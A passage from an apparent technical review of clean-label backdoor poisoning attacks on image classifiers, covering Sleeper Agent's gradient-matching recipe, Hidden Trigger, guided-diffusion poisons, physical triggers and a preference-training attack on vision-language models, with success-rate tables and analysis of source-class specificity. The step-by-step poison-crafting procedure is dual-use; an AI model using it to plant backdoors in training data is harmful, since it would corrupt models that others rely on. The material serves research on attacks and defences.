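The attacker can't influence the term with g_c. The last term equals η ‖∇L_adv‖ ‖g_p‖ cos γ, where γ is the angle between the adversarial gradient and the poison gradient. If the cosine is positive, the poisons lower the adversarial loss, and they lower it most when the two gradients point the same way. The victim's algorithm updates the weights to reduce the loss on correctly labelled cats, but the same update makes the network more likely to classify a patched dog as a cat.

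Suppose a model has only two parameters, the adversarial gradient is (3, 4), and the gradient of an unaltered cat picture is (4, −3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so training on the picture has no first-order effect on the adversarial loss. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly, and the picture's gradient becomes (4, 3), which raises the dot product to 12 + 12 = 24. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine rises from 0 to 24/25 = 0.96, and the alignment loss A falls from 1 to 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the altered picture lowers the adversarial loss by about 0.24.

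Clean pictures usually have the opposite effect, because many of them are dogs with the label "dog". Suppose they contribute a gradient of (−1, −2), whose product with the adversarial gradient is −11. With the unaltered cat, a step on all the pictures together raises the adversarial loss by about 0.11. With the altered cat, the products add up to 13 and the loss falls by about 0.13. The poisons' gradients therefore need to point in the right direction and be long enough to outweigh those of the clean pictures.

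The approximation holds only for small steps. Geiping and colleagues prove a more exact version. Let g be the gradient of the whole training loss, γ the angle between g and ∇L_adv, and C a bound on how fast ∇L_adv can change as the parameters move. A step is then certain to lower the adversarial loss if

ηC < cos γ × ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖g‖

(The main text of *Witches' Brew* inverts the ratio of lengths, but the proof in the appendix has it correct.) If the steps satisfy this condition and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive value, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero. Training then settles at a point where small changes no longer lower the adversarial loss, though that loss may still be high.

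The attack's weak point is its assumption that the gradients stay aligned while the victim trains. The attacker aligns them for only one set of parameters, the surrogate's, whereas the victim's network passes through thousands of others. No theorem guarantees that the alignment carries over, so the evidence for it is empirical. Geiping et al. measured the cosine similarity between the gradients during training and found that it stayed positive in a poisoned network but turned negative in a clean one after the first phase.

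The same argument applies wherever training follows gradients. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses this expansion to poison preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. The targets are models that answer questions about pictures. The attack needs no trigger and alters only the pictures, leaving the answers and preferences correct. With 2% of the data poisoned, up to 98% of the attacks succeeded, for example in making a model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden.

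### Making the poisons

Sleeper Agent's main version on CIFAR-10 proceeds as follows:

1. Train a surrogate network on clean data.
2. Compute the gradient of each target-class picture and select the M pictures with the longest gradients.
3. Give each selected picture a small random perturbation.
4. Compute the alignment loss A, using source-class pictures with the patch at random positions. Change the pixels of the poisons by one step that reduces A, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.
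5. Repeat step 4 until there have been 250 steps. After steps 50, 100, 150 and 200, retrain the surrogate on the training set with the current poisons in it.

In step 4 the attacker has to calculate how each poison's gradient changes with its pixels, which is a second derivative. Standard software can compute it, and the calculation uses only the poisons and some source-class pictures, so the attacker doesn't need to process the whole training set each time.

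The attacker also crops, shifts and flips the poisons at random during step 4, as the victim will probably do in training. Geiping's team found this essential for attacks on single photographs. Poisons made without these changes succeeded in every trial when the victim didn't use them either, but in only 32.5% of trials when the victim did. Applying the changes while making the poisons raised that rate to 91.25%.

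The selection in step 2 addresses the length of the gradients. A picture that the network already classifies with near certainty has a very short gradient, so turning it in the right direction achieves little. Minimising A does not correct this, because the cosine ignores length. Geiping's team also tried matching both length and direction by minimising the distance between the two gradients, but success on their standard network fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. Souri and colleagues keep the cosine and start from pictures with long gradients.

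Retraining the surrogate in step 5 makes it more like the victim's network, which trains on the poisons from the start and adapts to them. If the surrogate were trained only on clean data, the attacker might tune the poisons too closely to a clean network. With a retrained surrogate, the attacker can see how a network responds to the current poisons and adjust them over the next 50 steps.

The next table shows what each addition contributes on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 500 poisons and ε = 16. Its backdoor success rates, and all those that follow, are for patched pictures of the source class only.

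| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither addition, patch fixed in one corner | 19.25% |
| Neither addition, patch at random positions | 33.95% |
| With retraining | 59.42% |
| With selection of pictures | 63.49% |
| With both | 85.27% |

Each addition alone raises the success rate by 25 to 30 points, and their combined effect is nearly the sum of the two. The standard errors are between 3 and 6 points, so the difference between retraining and selection may be due to chance. Retraining eight times instead of four gained only about one more point and took much more computation. On ImageNet, two rounds of retraining doubled the success rate from 22% to 44%. Souri and colleagues also measured gradient alignment during the victim's training and found it much closer for poisons made with both additions than for those made with neither. This supports the gradient explanation, since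 the poisons that moved the victim's parameters in the intended direction were also the ones that worked.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In their main tests, Souri and colleagues poisoned 500 training images, chose the source and target classes at random, and used an 8 × 8 patch. The attacker's surrogate and the victim's network had the same architecture but different random starting weights.

| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures, before and after poisoning | Patched source-class pictures still classified correctly | Attack success rate |
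|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.31%, 92.16% | 12.96% | 85.27% |
| MobileNetV2 | 88.19%, 88.03% | 21.09% | 72.92% |
| VGG11 | 89.00%, 88.70% | 17.97% | 75.15% |

The loss of accuracy on clean pictures is too small for a victim to notice. On ResNet-18, 98% of patched pictures are classified either correctly or as the target class, so the patch rarely causes any other error. The choice of patch has little effect on the success rate, which averaged 82.05% over 24 further runs, each with a new random patch.

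A budget of 500 poisons is 1% of the training set but 10% of the target class, because all the poisons come from that class.

| Poisons | Share of the training set | Share of the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.71% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.76% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.48% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 8% | 81.44% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.27% |

Success doubles between 50 and 100 poisons and then levels off. The poisoned share of the target class is the better guide to how hard the attack would be in practice, because a victim who collects cat pictures from the web will gather them from many sources. Judging by the image searches that Schwarzschild's team ran, one large website could supply enough images to meet most of the budgets in the table, but an occasional contributor could not.

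The pixel limit affects Sleeper Agent much more than it affected the Hidden Trigger attack. With 500 poisons, Sleeper Agent's success rate fell from 85.27% at ε = 16 to 63.31% at 12 and 37.32% at 8. Saha and colleagues found almost no difference between limits of 8 and 32 for Hidden Trigger with frozen features. This is probably because small pixel changes were enough to match fixed features, while Sleeper Agent has to influence a network that keeps changing.

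He, Xu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main result in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*. They repeated the ResNet-18 test 50 times with random class pairs and longer training, and obtained success rates of 90.9% at ε = 16 and 31.5% at ε = 8. They then improved the method by shifting the surrogate's parameters a short way in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss before computing the adversarial gradient. The poisons must then also work on a network that is somewhat harder to attack than the surrogate, which makes them less dependent on the details of the victim's training. Success rose to 98.1% at ε = 16 and 49.3% at ε = 8.

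On CIFAR-100, He and colleagues measured 58.3% for Sleeper Agent and 72.4% for their own version. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a budget of 1% of the training set, drawn from the target class, covers all 500 training pictures of that class.

### ImageNet

Souri and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using a 30 × 30 patch and poisoning 0.05% of the training set. The success rate was 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2. Random guessing would give 0.1%, so the backdoor works, though the network doesn't classify most patched pictures as the target class.

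Souri and colleagues' budget of 500 poisoned pictures is again small next to the whole training set, about 1.28 million pictures for ImageNet, but it is about 40% of the target class, which has some 1,280. Halving the budget to 250 cut the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 to 27.33%, and lowering ε from 16 to 8 with 500 poisons cut it to 28%.

Accuracy on clean images fell from 69.76% to 67.84% on ResNet-18 and from 71.88% to 68.60% on MobileNetV2, a larger drop than on CIFAR-10. Differences in training may explain part of the drop. The clean networks' figures match those of publicly available pretrained models, while Souri's team trained the poisoned networks themselves on a different schedule.

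### When the attacker does not know the architecture

Under the threat model, the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, but the rates so far come from tests in which the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture. Souri and colleagues tested the harder case of an unknown architecture on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and ε = 16. The columns show the victim's network.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
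|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, with retraining | 85.27% | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 | 70.30% | not tested | 46.48% |
| Four networks, none with the victim's architecture | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six networks, two of each architecture in the columns | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

With a single surrogate, changing the architecture cuts the success rate to about a third. Using several different surrogates recovers much of the loss, even though the attacker didn't retrain them. When the set includes the victim's architecture, one set of poisons works on all three networks, so an attacker who can guess that the victim will use one of a few popular designs has a good chance of success. The 70.30% in the second row comes from a mild test of an unknown architecture, since ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

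Transfer also depends on its direction. Poisons made on VGG11 succeeded 57.47% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 31.96% for poisons made on ResNet-18 and tested on VGG11. For poisons made on ResNet-18, He et al. obtained nearly the same rates as Souri et al., with 30.2% on MobileNetV2 and 31.9% on VGG11. The rate was 24.7% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture. Their improved version added 7.4 percentage points on MobileNetV2, 5.5 on VGG11 and 1.6 on the vision transformer, leaving all three rates below 40%. In the same series of tests, it added 5.3 points on ResNet-18.

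### Poisons from any class

The alignment loss doesn't require the poisons to belong to the target class. The attacker can also perturb a picture of a truck labeled "truck" so that its gradient aligns with the adversarial gradient. Feature collision doesn't allow this, because a truck with the features of a patched dog would train the network to classify patched dogs as trucks.

Souri and colleagues also tested poisons drawn from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, choosing the pictures with the longest gradients. The attack success rate was 41.90% with 500 poisons (1% of the training set) and 66.51% with 1,500 (3%). With 500 poisons, success was half as high as with target-class pictures. Even 1,500 poisons from all classes did no better than 250 from the target class, which reached 72.48%. This is probably because, if the target class is "cat", a cat picture's gradient already raises the network's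 score for "cat", as the adversarial gradient requires. A truck picture's gradient mainly raises the score for "truck", so small pixel changes have to turn it much further to match the adversarial gradient.

The result still matters in practice, because an attacker may not have enough pictures of the target class, and poisons spread over many classes make up a smaller share of each. But it does not concern which pictures the trigger affects. The attacker still chose one source class, computed the adversarial gradient from patched pictures of that class, and aimed to have them classified as one target class. Souri and colleagues' heading for this test, "Sleeper Agent Can Poison Images in Any Class", means that the altered training pictures can come from any class, not that the trigger works on any class.

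### Guided diffusion poisoning

Selecting pictures with long gradients helped so much that the same lead author later generated suitable pictures instead. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, a classifier steers the picture towards the target class, so that it looks like an ordinary cat, and a second, much weaker adjustment lowers Sleeper Agent's alignment loss.

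The generated pictures already have gradients close to the one the attacker wants. The attacker then runs Sleeper Agent on them as usual, keeping each pixel within ε of its generated value. Some pictures turn out badly, so the attacker makes more than needed and keeps those with the lowest loss. These replace randomly chosen target-class pictures in the victim's training set.

The gains are largest with very few poisons, where Sleeper Agent is weak. The table gives success rates on ResNet-18, averaged over ten random pairs of classes.

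| Setting | Sleeper Agent | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25 poisons, ε = 16 | 13.44% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 poisons, ε = 16 | 29.11% | 47.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 poisons, ε = 12 | 13.58% | 25.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 poisons, ε = 8 | 6.91% | 12.89% |
| ImageNet, 100 poisons, ε = 16 | 3.50% | 14.00% |

The new run of Sleeper Agent with 50 poisons had an attack success rate of 29.11%, compared with 24.71% in the original paper. This difference is well within the variation between runs. With guided diffusion, 50 poisons are about as effective as 100 selected photographs were in the original tests.

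The improvement is larger on some unknown architectures than on others. With 50 poisons made on ResNet-18, success rose from 15.74% to 39.64% on ResNet-34, but only from 9.20% to 13.24% on MobileNetV2 and from 11.20% to 12.62% on VGG11. Starting from better pictures seems to help mainly when the victim's network resembles the attacker's.

A generated picture could change so much that its label no longer fits, which would make the attack dirty-label. To check this, Souri, Bansal and colleagues asked people to sort 500 generated pictures, without the final pixel changes, and 500 real ones into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The participants chose the intended class for 96.8% of the generated pictures and 93% of the real ones. However, the attacker needs a diffusion model trained on the victim's kind of data, which requires most or all of the training set.

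Souri, Bansal and colleagues first define a backdoor broadly, as affecting any picture with the trigger, and their formula averages the loss over a distribution of pictures without restricting it to one class. Their threat model is narrower, with backdoor attacks that "operate on a one-to-one basis", and in the experiments they measure success only on patched pictures from one chosen class. (They call this class the "target", though most of the literature calls it the "source".) They list the one-to-one restriction among their assumptions and do not argue that gradient matching requires it.

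## Why the two methods are said to work for only one source class

Zeng and colleagues argue that the two methods work for only one source class, giving each method a few sentences in their review of earlier attacks. They accept that an attack which pastes a visible patch on correctly labelled cats can cover every class. There, the patch appears only on cats in the training set, and the attacker never chooses a source class. In a hidden-trigger attack, the poisons must imitate patched pictures, so the attacker has to choose what those pictures show.

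### The argument

For the Hidden Trigger attack, with dogs as the source class and cats as the target class, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The attacker gives a picture of a cat nearly the same features as a patched picture of a dog.
2. The picture is labelled "cat", so training moves the boundary until that part of feature space belongs to the cats.
3. Patched dogs lie in that part of feature space, so the network classifies them as cats.
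4. Patched pictures of other classes lie elsewhere, so the trigger does not affect them.

Zeng and colleagues state the first three steps and then conclude that the trigger can work on only one class. That conclusion depends on step 4, which they never state. Just before the conclusion, they write the opposite, that "any input with the trigger will likely be classified into the target class". Whether step 4 holds depends on where patched horses and trucks lie relative to the new boundary, and only an experiment can determine that.

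For Sleeper Agent, they argue instead that the restriction comes from the algorithm, which aligns the poisons' gradient with that of patched pictures from one class. They concede that the mathematical formulation "is general and seems to support all-to-one attacks". They are right about the algorithm, which takes a single source label as an input. But the formulation is no more general, because its adversarial loss is an average over the same class. An attacker could change both the formulation and the algorithm to average over every class except the target.

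"Can only support one-to-one attacks" could therefore mean any of three things:

- **Design:** the attacker makes the poisons from patched pictures of one source class.
- **Reach:** the attacker cannot make the trigger work on many classes, even by using patched pictures of all of them.
- **Side effects:** if the attacker makes the poisons from patched dogs, the network still classifies patched horses and trucks correctly.

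A method could be designed for dogs and still affect horses, or it could reach every class once somebody changed the design.

As published, both methods are designed for one source class, and later users have mostly kept to that design. He et al. draw one source class and one target class at random for each run. In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021), one run of Sleeper Agent poisons pictures of dogs so that the network classifies patched horses as dogs. These examples show how researchers use the methods, but they provide little evidence about the methods' reach or side effects.

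### Hidden Trigger with 19 source classes

Saha and colleagues had already tested how widely their own attack worked. They combined their ten random pairs of ImageNet classes into one set of 20 and trained the last layer of AlexNet to tell all 20 apart. Each class had about 1,100 training pictures and 50 test pictures, plus 200 separate pictures for making poisons. They added 400 poisons to the target class.

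The single-source version reused the poisons from the two-class experiments and attacked one source class at a time. On average, the network assigned 69.3% of patched source-class pictures to the target class. In the multi-source version, the attacker wanted patched pictures of any of the other 19 classes to be classified as the target class. The success rate over those classes was 30.7%, and the network still classified 88.5% of clean pictures correctly.

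Saha and colleagues use 5% for comparison, the rate that random guessing among 20 classes would give. That baseline is high, because a network that is right 88.5% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly would put about 0.6% of the other classes' clean pictures in the target class. So the multi-source attack clearly works, though less than half as well as the single-source one.

The next table compares these results with the two-class result for 400 poisons and with another series of results from a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each success rate is measured on patched pictures from the attacked source classes.

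| Classes in the classifier | Source classes attacked | Poisons | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 400 | 78.6% |
| 20 | 1 | 400 | 69.3% |
| 20 | 19 | 400 | 30.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 400 | 36.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 600 | 49.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 800 | 59.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 63.4% |

The likely cause of the fall from 69.3% to 30.7% is the variety of the source pictures. Attacking one source class also gets harder as the classifier has more classes, because a misclassified patched picture can end up in more classes other than the target. But that cannot explain this fall, since both classifiers had 20 classes.

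Saha and colleagues explain that pictures from many classes vary so much that a small set of poisons can hardly represent them all in feature space. Their algorithm resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre towards its points. The poisons act as the centres, and each comes to represent the patched pictures around it. All 400 poisons cover a single cluster of patched pictures when there is one source class, but 19 classes leave only about 21 poisons per cluster. A poison that the algorithm pairs with a coffeepot in one round and a partridge in the next may end up resembling neither.

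If this is right, more poisons should help. They did in the 1,000-class experiments with a single source class, although the gains shrank. The first 200 extra poisons added 13 percentage points and the last 200 added only 4. Saha and colleagues did not vary the number of poisons in the multi-source attack, so their paper does not show how many it would take to reach 69%. The numbers of poisons are also already large. The 400 poisons made up about 27% of the target class in the 20-class experiments. With 1,000 poisons, an ImageNet class of about 1,280 pictures would contain almost as many poisons as ordinary pictures.

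The 30.7% is an average over 19 classes, and the paper does not give a figure for each class. The trigger might have worked moderately well on all of them, or very well on six and hardly at all on the rest. The experiment also used frozen features that the attacker knew. On networks trained from scratch, the Hidden Trigger attack fails even with one source class, so it hardly matters how many classes it could cover there.

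Still, the experiment contradicts the claim that the method cannot cover many classes. Zeng and colleagues do not mention the experiment in their argument. A fairer entry in their table would have been "partially satisfied", a mark they use elsewhere in the table.

### Averaging Sleeper Agent's gradient over classes

The original Sleeper Agent paper contains no comparable experiment, but we can work out what the attacker would lose by averaging the adversarial loss over several source classes.

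Suppose there are k source classes, and gᵢ is the gradient of the adversarial loss on patched pictures of class i. The gradient of the average loss is the mean of these gradients:

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k) / k

To keep the algebra simple, assume that every gᵢ has length 1 and that the cosine between any two of them is ρ. The dot product of ḡ with one class's gradient then contains one term equal to 1 and k − 1 terms equal to ρ:

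ḡ · gᵢ = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The squared length of ḡ is the average of these dot products over all the classes. They are all equal, so it is the same number. Dividing the dot product by the length of ḡ gives

cos(ḡ, gᵢ) = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

This is the alignment that each class gets if the poisons match the mean perfectly. Each target has nine possible source classes in CIFAR-10 and 999 in ImageNet. The table compares these two cases with an attack whose poisons perfectly match the gradient of one class.

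| Cosine between classes, ρ | Nine-class attack: alignment with each class | 999-class attack: alignment with each class | One-class attack: alignment with each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

These numbers illustrate the geometry and are not measurements. Real gradients differ in length, real poisons match them imperfectly, and both change during training.

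For a small training step, the fall in a class's adversarial loss is proportional to the alignment. With ρ = 0.1, the nine-class attack lowers each class's loss about 45% as fast as an attack on that class alone. The attacker could try to compensate with more poisons, but training on clean pictures works against the attack, and the poisons' weaker effect may not outweigh it. Dividing the poisons equally among the classes would not avoid the slowdown either, because training adds up the gradients of all the poisons, and their total would point in the same direction as the mean.

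If ρ is above zero, the alignment never falls below √ρ, however many classes are added. If the gradients are perpendicular, the alignment with k targets is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two targets and 0.5 for four. Geiping's team found that their success rate fell at a similar pace when they aimed gradient matching at two and then four unpatched photographs, which have little in common. Success rates are not proportional to alignment, though, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

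Patched pictures have more in common, and the gradients in the last layer show roughly how much. If the network still confidently classifies a patched dog with features f as a dog, training has to lower the dog score and raise the cat score to change the answer to "cat". Training moves the weights against the gradient, so with the usual loss the gradient is about +f for the weights of the dog score, −f for the weights of the cat score, and close to zero for all the others. For a patched horse with features f′, the gradient is about +f′ for the weights of the horse score and −f′ for those of the cat score.

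The two gradients overlap only in the weights of the cat score, so their dot product is f · f′. Their lengths are √2 ‖f‖ and √2 ‖f′‖. The cosine between them is therefore half the cosine between the features:

ρ = ½ cos(f, f′)

In ResNet-18, the features that reach the last layer are never negative, so cos(f, f′) lies between 0 and 1, and ρ lies between 0 and 0.5. ρ approaches 0.5 when patched dogs and patched horses have almost the same features. Even then, half of what the network has to learn is specific to each class, because it must stop classifying patched dogs as dogs and patched horses as horses. The calculation applies only to the last layer of a network that still assigns high probability to the correct class, and the cosine may be higher or lower in other layers.

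An all-class version of Sleeper Agent would thus probably be weaker than the published one at the same budget, but the mathematics gives no reason why it must fail. It would not require much more data, because the attacker already needs pictures of all the classes to train a surrogate. Souri and colleagues did not test such a version, and neither did He and colleagues in their extension of the method. Whether the method can work for all classes is still unknown, although Zeng and colleagues treat the question as settled.

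The last column of the table is also relevant to side effects. If poisons perfectly match the gradient for patched dogs, their alignment with the gradient for patched horses is ρ. With ρ = 0.5, an attack on dogs alone would also lower the adversarial loss for horses, at half the rate. A larger ρ therefore makes it easier to attack many classes at once, but it also makes a one-class attack less selective. Such an attack leaves the other classes alone if ρ is close to zero, and will probably affect some of them if ρ is large.

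### Patched pictures of other classes

The two-feature example shows how such side effects arise. After the attack, the last layer's score was x + 1.5y, where y responds to the patch, and a positive score meant "cat". The attacker had made the poisons from patched dogs at (−2, 2). Suppose the network also receives patched horses, which lie at (−2.5, 2), and patched trucks, which lie at (−6, 2).

| Patched pictures | Features | Score before, x | Score after, x + 1.5y |
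|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (−2, 2) | −2, not a cat | 1, cat |
| Horses | (−2.5, 2) | −2.5, not a cat | 0.5, cat |
| Trucks | (−6, 2) | −6, not a cat | −3, not a cat |

The patch adds 3 to the score of any picture. This moves every class whose ordinary score is above −3 across the boundary, whether or not the attacker used that class to make poisons. Horses cross because they were already fairly close to the boundary, while trucks were too far away. Step 4 in the argument of Zeng and colleagues therefore holds for trucks but not for horses.

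A real network is more complicated, and might have a feature that responds to a patch on a dog but much less to a patch on a horse. This would make the attack more selective. But the training set does not train the network to tell these cases apart. It contains no patched horses labelled "horse", so training never penalises the network for classifying them as cats. An attacker who did not mind showing the trigger could add such pictures, but a hidden-trigger attacker would need another way to make the attack selective.

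Saha and colleagues could have measured the side effects directly in the 20-class experiment. They had ten networks, each with a backdoor for one source class, and they had test pictures of 18 other classes to patch, but they reported the success rate only for the source class.

### Sunglasses, tennis balls and accidental activation

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) provides a measurement for triggers that are real objects. It adapts both methods to triggers that a person can wear or hold in front of a camera, so the attacker need not edit any picture when the model is in use. In its example, an employee puts on a special pair of sunglasses so that a face-recognition system mistakes the employee for the chief executive and gives access to confidential documents.

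The attack is deliberately one-to-one because a trigger that works on only one class is an advantage for this attacker. If the sunglasses worked for everyone, innocent colleagues would set off the backdoor by accident and report the fault.

Dao and colleagues photographed ten volunteers, each of whom was one class. They took 3,344 pictures without a trigger and 9,790 with one of seven facial accessories, and collected another 8,104 to study accidental activation. The victim retrained a ResNet-50 that already recognised faces. The attacker knew this architecture but did not control the training. The attacker altered 5% or 10% of the target person's pictures. None of the altered pictures contained the trigger.

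With 10% of the target person's pictures poisoned and ε = 16, gradient matching, the method behind Sleeper Agent, succeeded on 97.8% to 100% of the source person's pictures with sunglasses across five source-target pairs. Feature matching, which is based on the Hidden Trigger attack, succeeded on 0% to 86.9%. Both did much worse in a second experiment, where a tennis ball next to a cat was meant to make the network classify the picture as another animal, such as "fox" or "tapir". Gradient matching succeeded in 10.3% to 36.3% of those cases and feature matching in at most 0.2%. Dao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because sunglasses hide the eyes, which the network needs to recognise a face, whereas a tennis ball leaves the cat fully visible.

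The paper describes its attack as source-specific, meaning that only source-class images can activate the backdoor. It attributes this to the poisons carrying features of both the source class and the trigger, so that the network learns to respond to the two together. Its own measurements show that the restriction holds only in part. When people other than the source person appeared with the trigger, the two reported rates of accidental activation were 12.5% and 13.9%. For objects that only resembled the trigger, the rates were 50.8% and 0.7%.

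The attack on faces was fairly selective, since it succeeded nearly 100% of the time for the source person and far less often for other people. The rates for other people are still too high for the employee with the sunglasses, because roughly one in eight pictures of colleagues wearing the trigger would produce the wrong name. Faces are also a hard test of selectivity, because two people's faces share more features than a dog and a truck do. By the reasoning above, accidental activation should be more common among faces than among the classes of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

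Some accidental activation may have nothing to do with the poisons. For one pair of volunteers, the network classified 26.2% of the source person's sunglasses pictures as the target person before Dao and colleagues added any trigger pictures to the training set. They suspect this happened because the target person's ordinary glasses looked like the sunglasses. Without a clean network's rate for comparison, it is hard to say how much of a rate such as 12.5% comes from the attack.

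To make the trigger more selective, Dao and colleagues added "repel terms" to the adversarial loss. These reduce the network's response to trigger pictures of people the attacker does not want to affect. The poisons then have the same effect as correctly labelled trigger pictures of those people, without showing the trigger. Accidental activation by other people fell from 12.5% to 3.9% and from 13.9% to 2.5%. These terms would be unnecessary if the two methods could only affect one class.

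Two years later, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong, strengthened both methods. It treats the attack as a form of dataset distillation, which condenses a large training set into a small one with the same effect. Here the large set would be mislabelled source-class pictures containing the trigger, and the small set is the correctly labelled poisons.

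Their gradient matching keeps Sleeper Agent's alignment loss but samples the surrogate's parameters from several stages of training, so that the poisons work throughout the victim's training and not just at the end. It also replaces the usual loss on trigger pictures with

max(F_s(x) − F_t(x), −c)

where F_s and F_t are the network's scores for the source and target classes, and c sets how far the target's score should exceed the source's. This ties the attack more closely to one class, since Sleeper Agent's loss contains only the target label. An attacker who wanted to cover every class could use the score of each picture's own class in place of F_s.

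The new version of feature matching brings the average features of the poisons close to the average features of the trigger pictures, instead of pairing individual pictures. The table compares the old and new methods on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with the victim retraining every layer. All the rates are for pictures of cats.

| Method | Cat with tennis ball, classified as koala | Cat with phone, classified as red panda |
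|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent | 62.9% | 51.1% |
| New gradient matching | 74.2% | 65.5% |
| Hidden Trigger | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| New feature matching | 57.5% | 30.1% |

The change to feature matching made by far the larger difference. It might also help with many source classes, because matching an average does not require a separate group of poisons for each class. However, Dao and colleagues attacked only one source class per trigger. All 1,406 of their animal pictures with a tennis ball, phone or book are of cats, so the dataset does not show how the network would classify a fox beside a tennis ball, for example.

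The evidence supports the claim that the two methods were designed for one source class, but not the stronger claims about their reach and side effects. The Hidden Trigger attack has worked on 19 classes at once, though at less than half its usual success rate, and a trigger built for one person's face sometimes worked on other people's. Yang and colleagues more accurately described the two methods in 2026 as "mainly studied in source-specific settings".

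## What an attack success rate measures

Souri and colleagues' main result for Sleeper Agent is an attack success rate of 85.27% on CIFAR-10. For each network, they patched pictures from only the source class, so the rate doesn't measure how the network would classify patched pictures from the eight classes that are neither source nor target. The rate also depends on how many classes the network has, how large the patch is and which source and target classes the attacker picks.

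### Source-class and all-class rates

For a trained network and a target class t, let R(c) be the share of triggered pictures of class c that the network classifies as t. If the attack has one source class s, the source-class rate is R(s). With K classes, the all-class rate is the average over the K − 1 classes other than the target:

R_all = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ R(c), summed over every class c except t

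The sum leaves out the target class because a network that classifies a patched cat as a cat has made no mistake.

Researchers use "attack success rate" for two quantities. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, calculate it from triggered images of the source class. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) calculates it from triggered images of every non-target class. Abad and colleagues divide the number of backdoor activations by the number of triggered inputs, but don't specify which classes the inputs come from.

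The definition in *Low-ASR Backdoors* counts pictures rather than classes. It equals R_all if every class has the same number of test pictures, as in CIFAR-10. In a commonly used set of German traffic signs, the largest classes have ten times as many training pictures as the smallest. If the test pictures are as unevenly distributed, a trigger that works only on common signs will have a higher success rate by picture than by class.

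An attacker who only wants patched dogs classified as cats cares about R(dog), and one who wants the patch to work on anything cares about R_all. Other attacks fall between these extremes, since the attacker can choose any number of source classes from 1 to K − 1, as *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out.

The all-class rate is measured by testing a single network on patched pictures of all classes, so averaging source-class rates over many pairs of classes does not produce it. Souri's team drew a new pair for each run, so their average covers many source classes, but each network had its own poisons and was tested on patched pictures of only one class.

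### What a source-class rate implies for the other classes

Suppose we know R(s) and nothing about the remaining K − 2 classes. Each of their rates lies between 0 and 1, so together they add between 0 and K − 2 to the sum. The all-class rate therefore lies in the range

R(s) / (K − 1) ≤ R_all ≤ (R(s) + K − 2) / (K − 1)

For Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10, the lower limit is 0.8527 / 9, or 9.5%, and the upper limit is 8.8527 / 9, or 98.4%. The next table gives both limits for other results.

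| Attack and data | Classes | Source-class rate | Lowest possible all-class rate | Highest possible all-class rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Trigger, pairs of ImageNet classes | 2 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Sleeper Agent, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85.27% | 9.5% | 98.4% |
| Hidden Trigger, 20 ImageNet classes | 20 | 69.3% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| Sleeper Agent, ImageNet | 1,000 | 44% | 0.04% | 99.9% |

With K classes, the gap between the lower and upper limits on the all-class rate is (K − 2) / (K − 1), whatever the source-class rate. With two classes the gap is zero, because the source is the only non-target class. With ten classes it is 89 percentage points, and with 1,000 classes the source-class rate hardly restricts the all-class rate. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't narrow the range either, because those pictures have no patch.

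An all-class rate, R_all, gives a useful lower limit on the rate for a single class, R(s), only if R_all is very high. Rearranging the upper limit gives R(s) ≥ (K − 1)R_all − (K − 2). With ten classes, an all-class rate of 98% means that the trigger works on at least 82% of pictures in every class. If the all-class rate is 90%, the rate for one class could be as low as 10%.

The rates for other classes can be far from zero even when the attacker wanted only one source class. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) measured these rates for a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. They added 1,000 automobile pictures with a trigger and a false label to the training set. The trigger was either a change to four pixels or a faint chessboard over the whole picture. They trained 25 networks with each trigger, and the average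 source-class rate was 97.8% for the four-pixel trigger and 97.4% for the chessboard.

Xiang and colleagues then put the trigger on the test pictures of the eight other classes, which gave 200 more rates for each kind of trigger. The trigger also caused many of the networks to misclassify a large share of pictures from some of these classes as the target class. The researchers call this "collateral damage" and attribute it to those classes' similarity to the source class.

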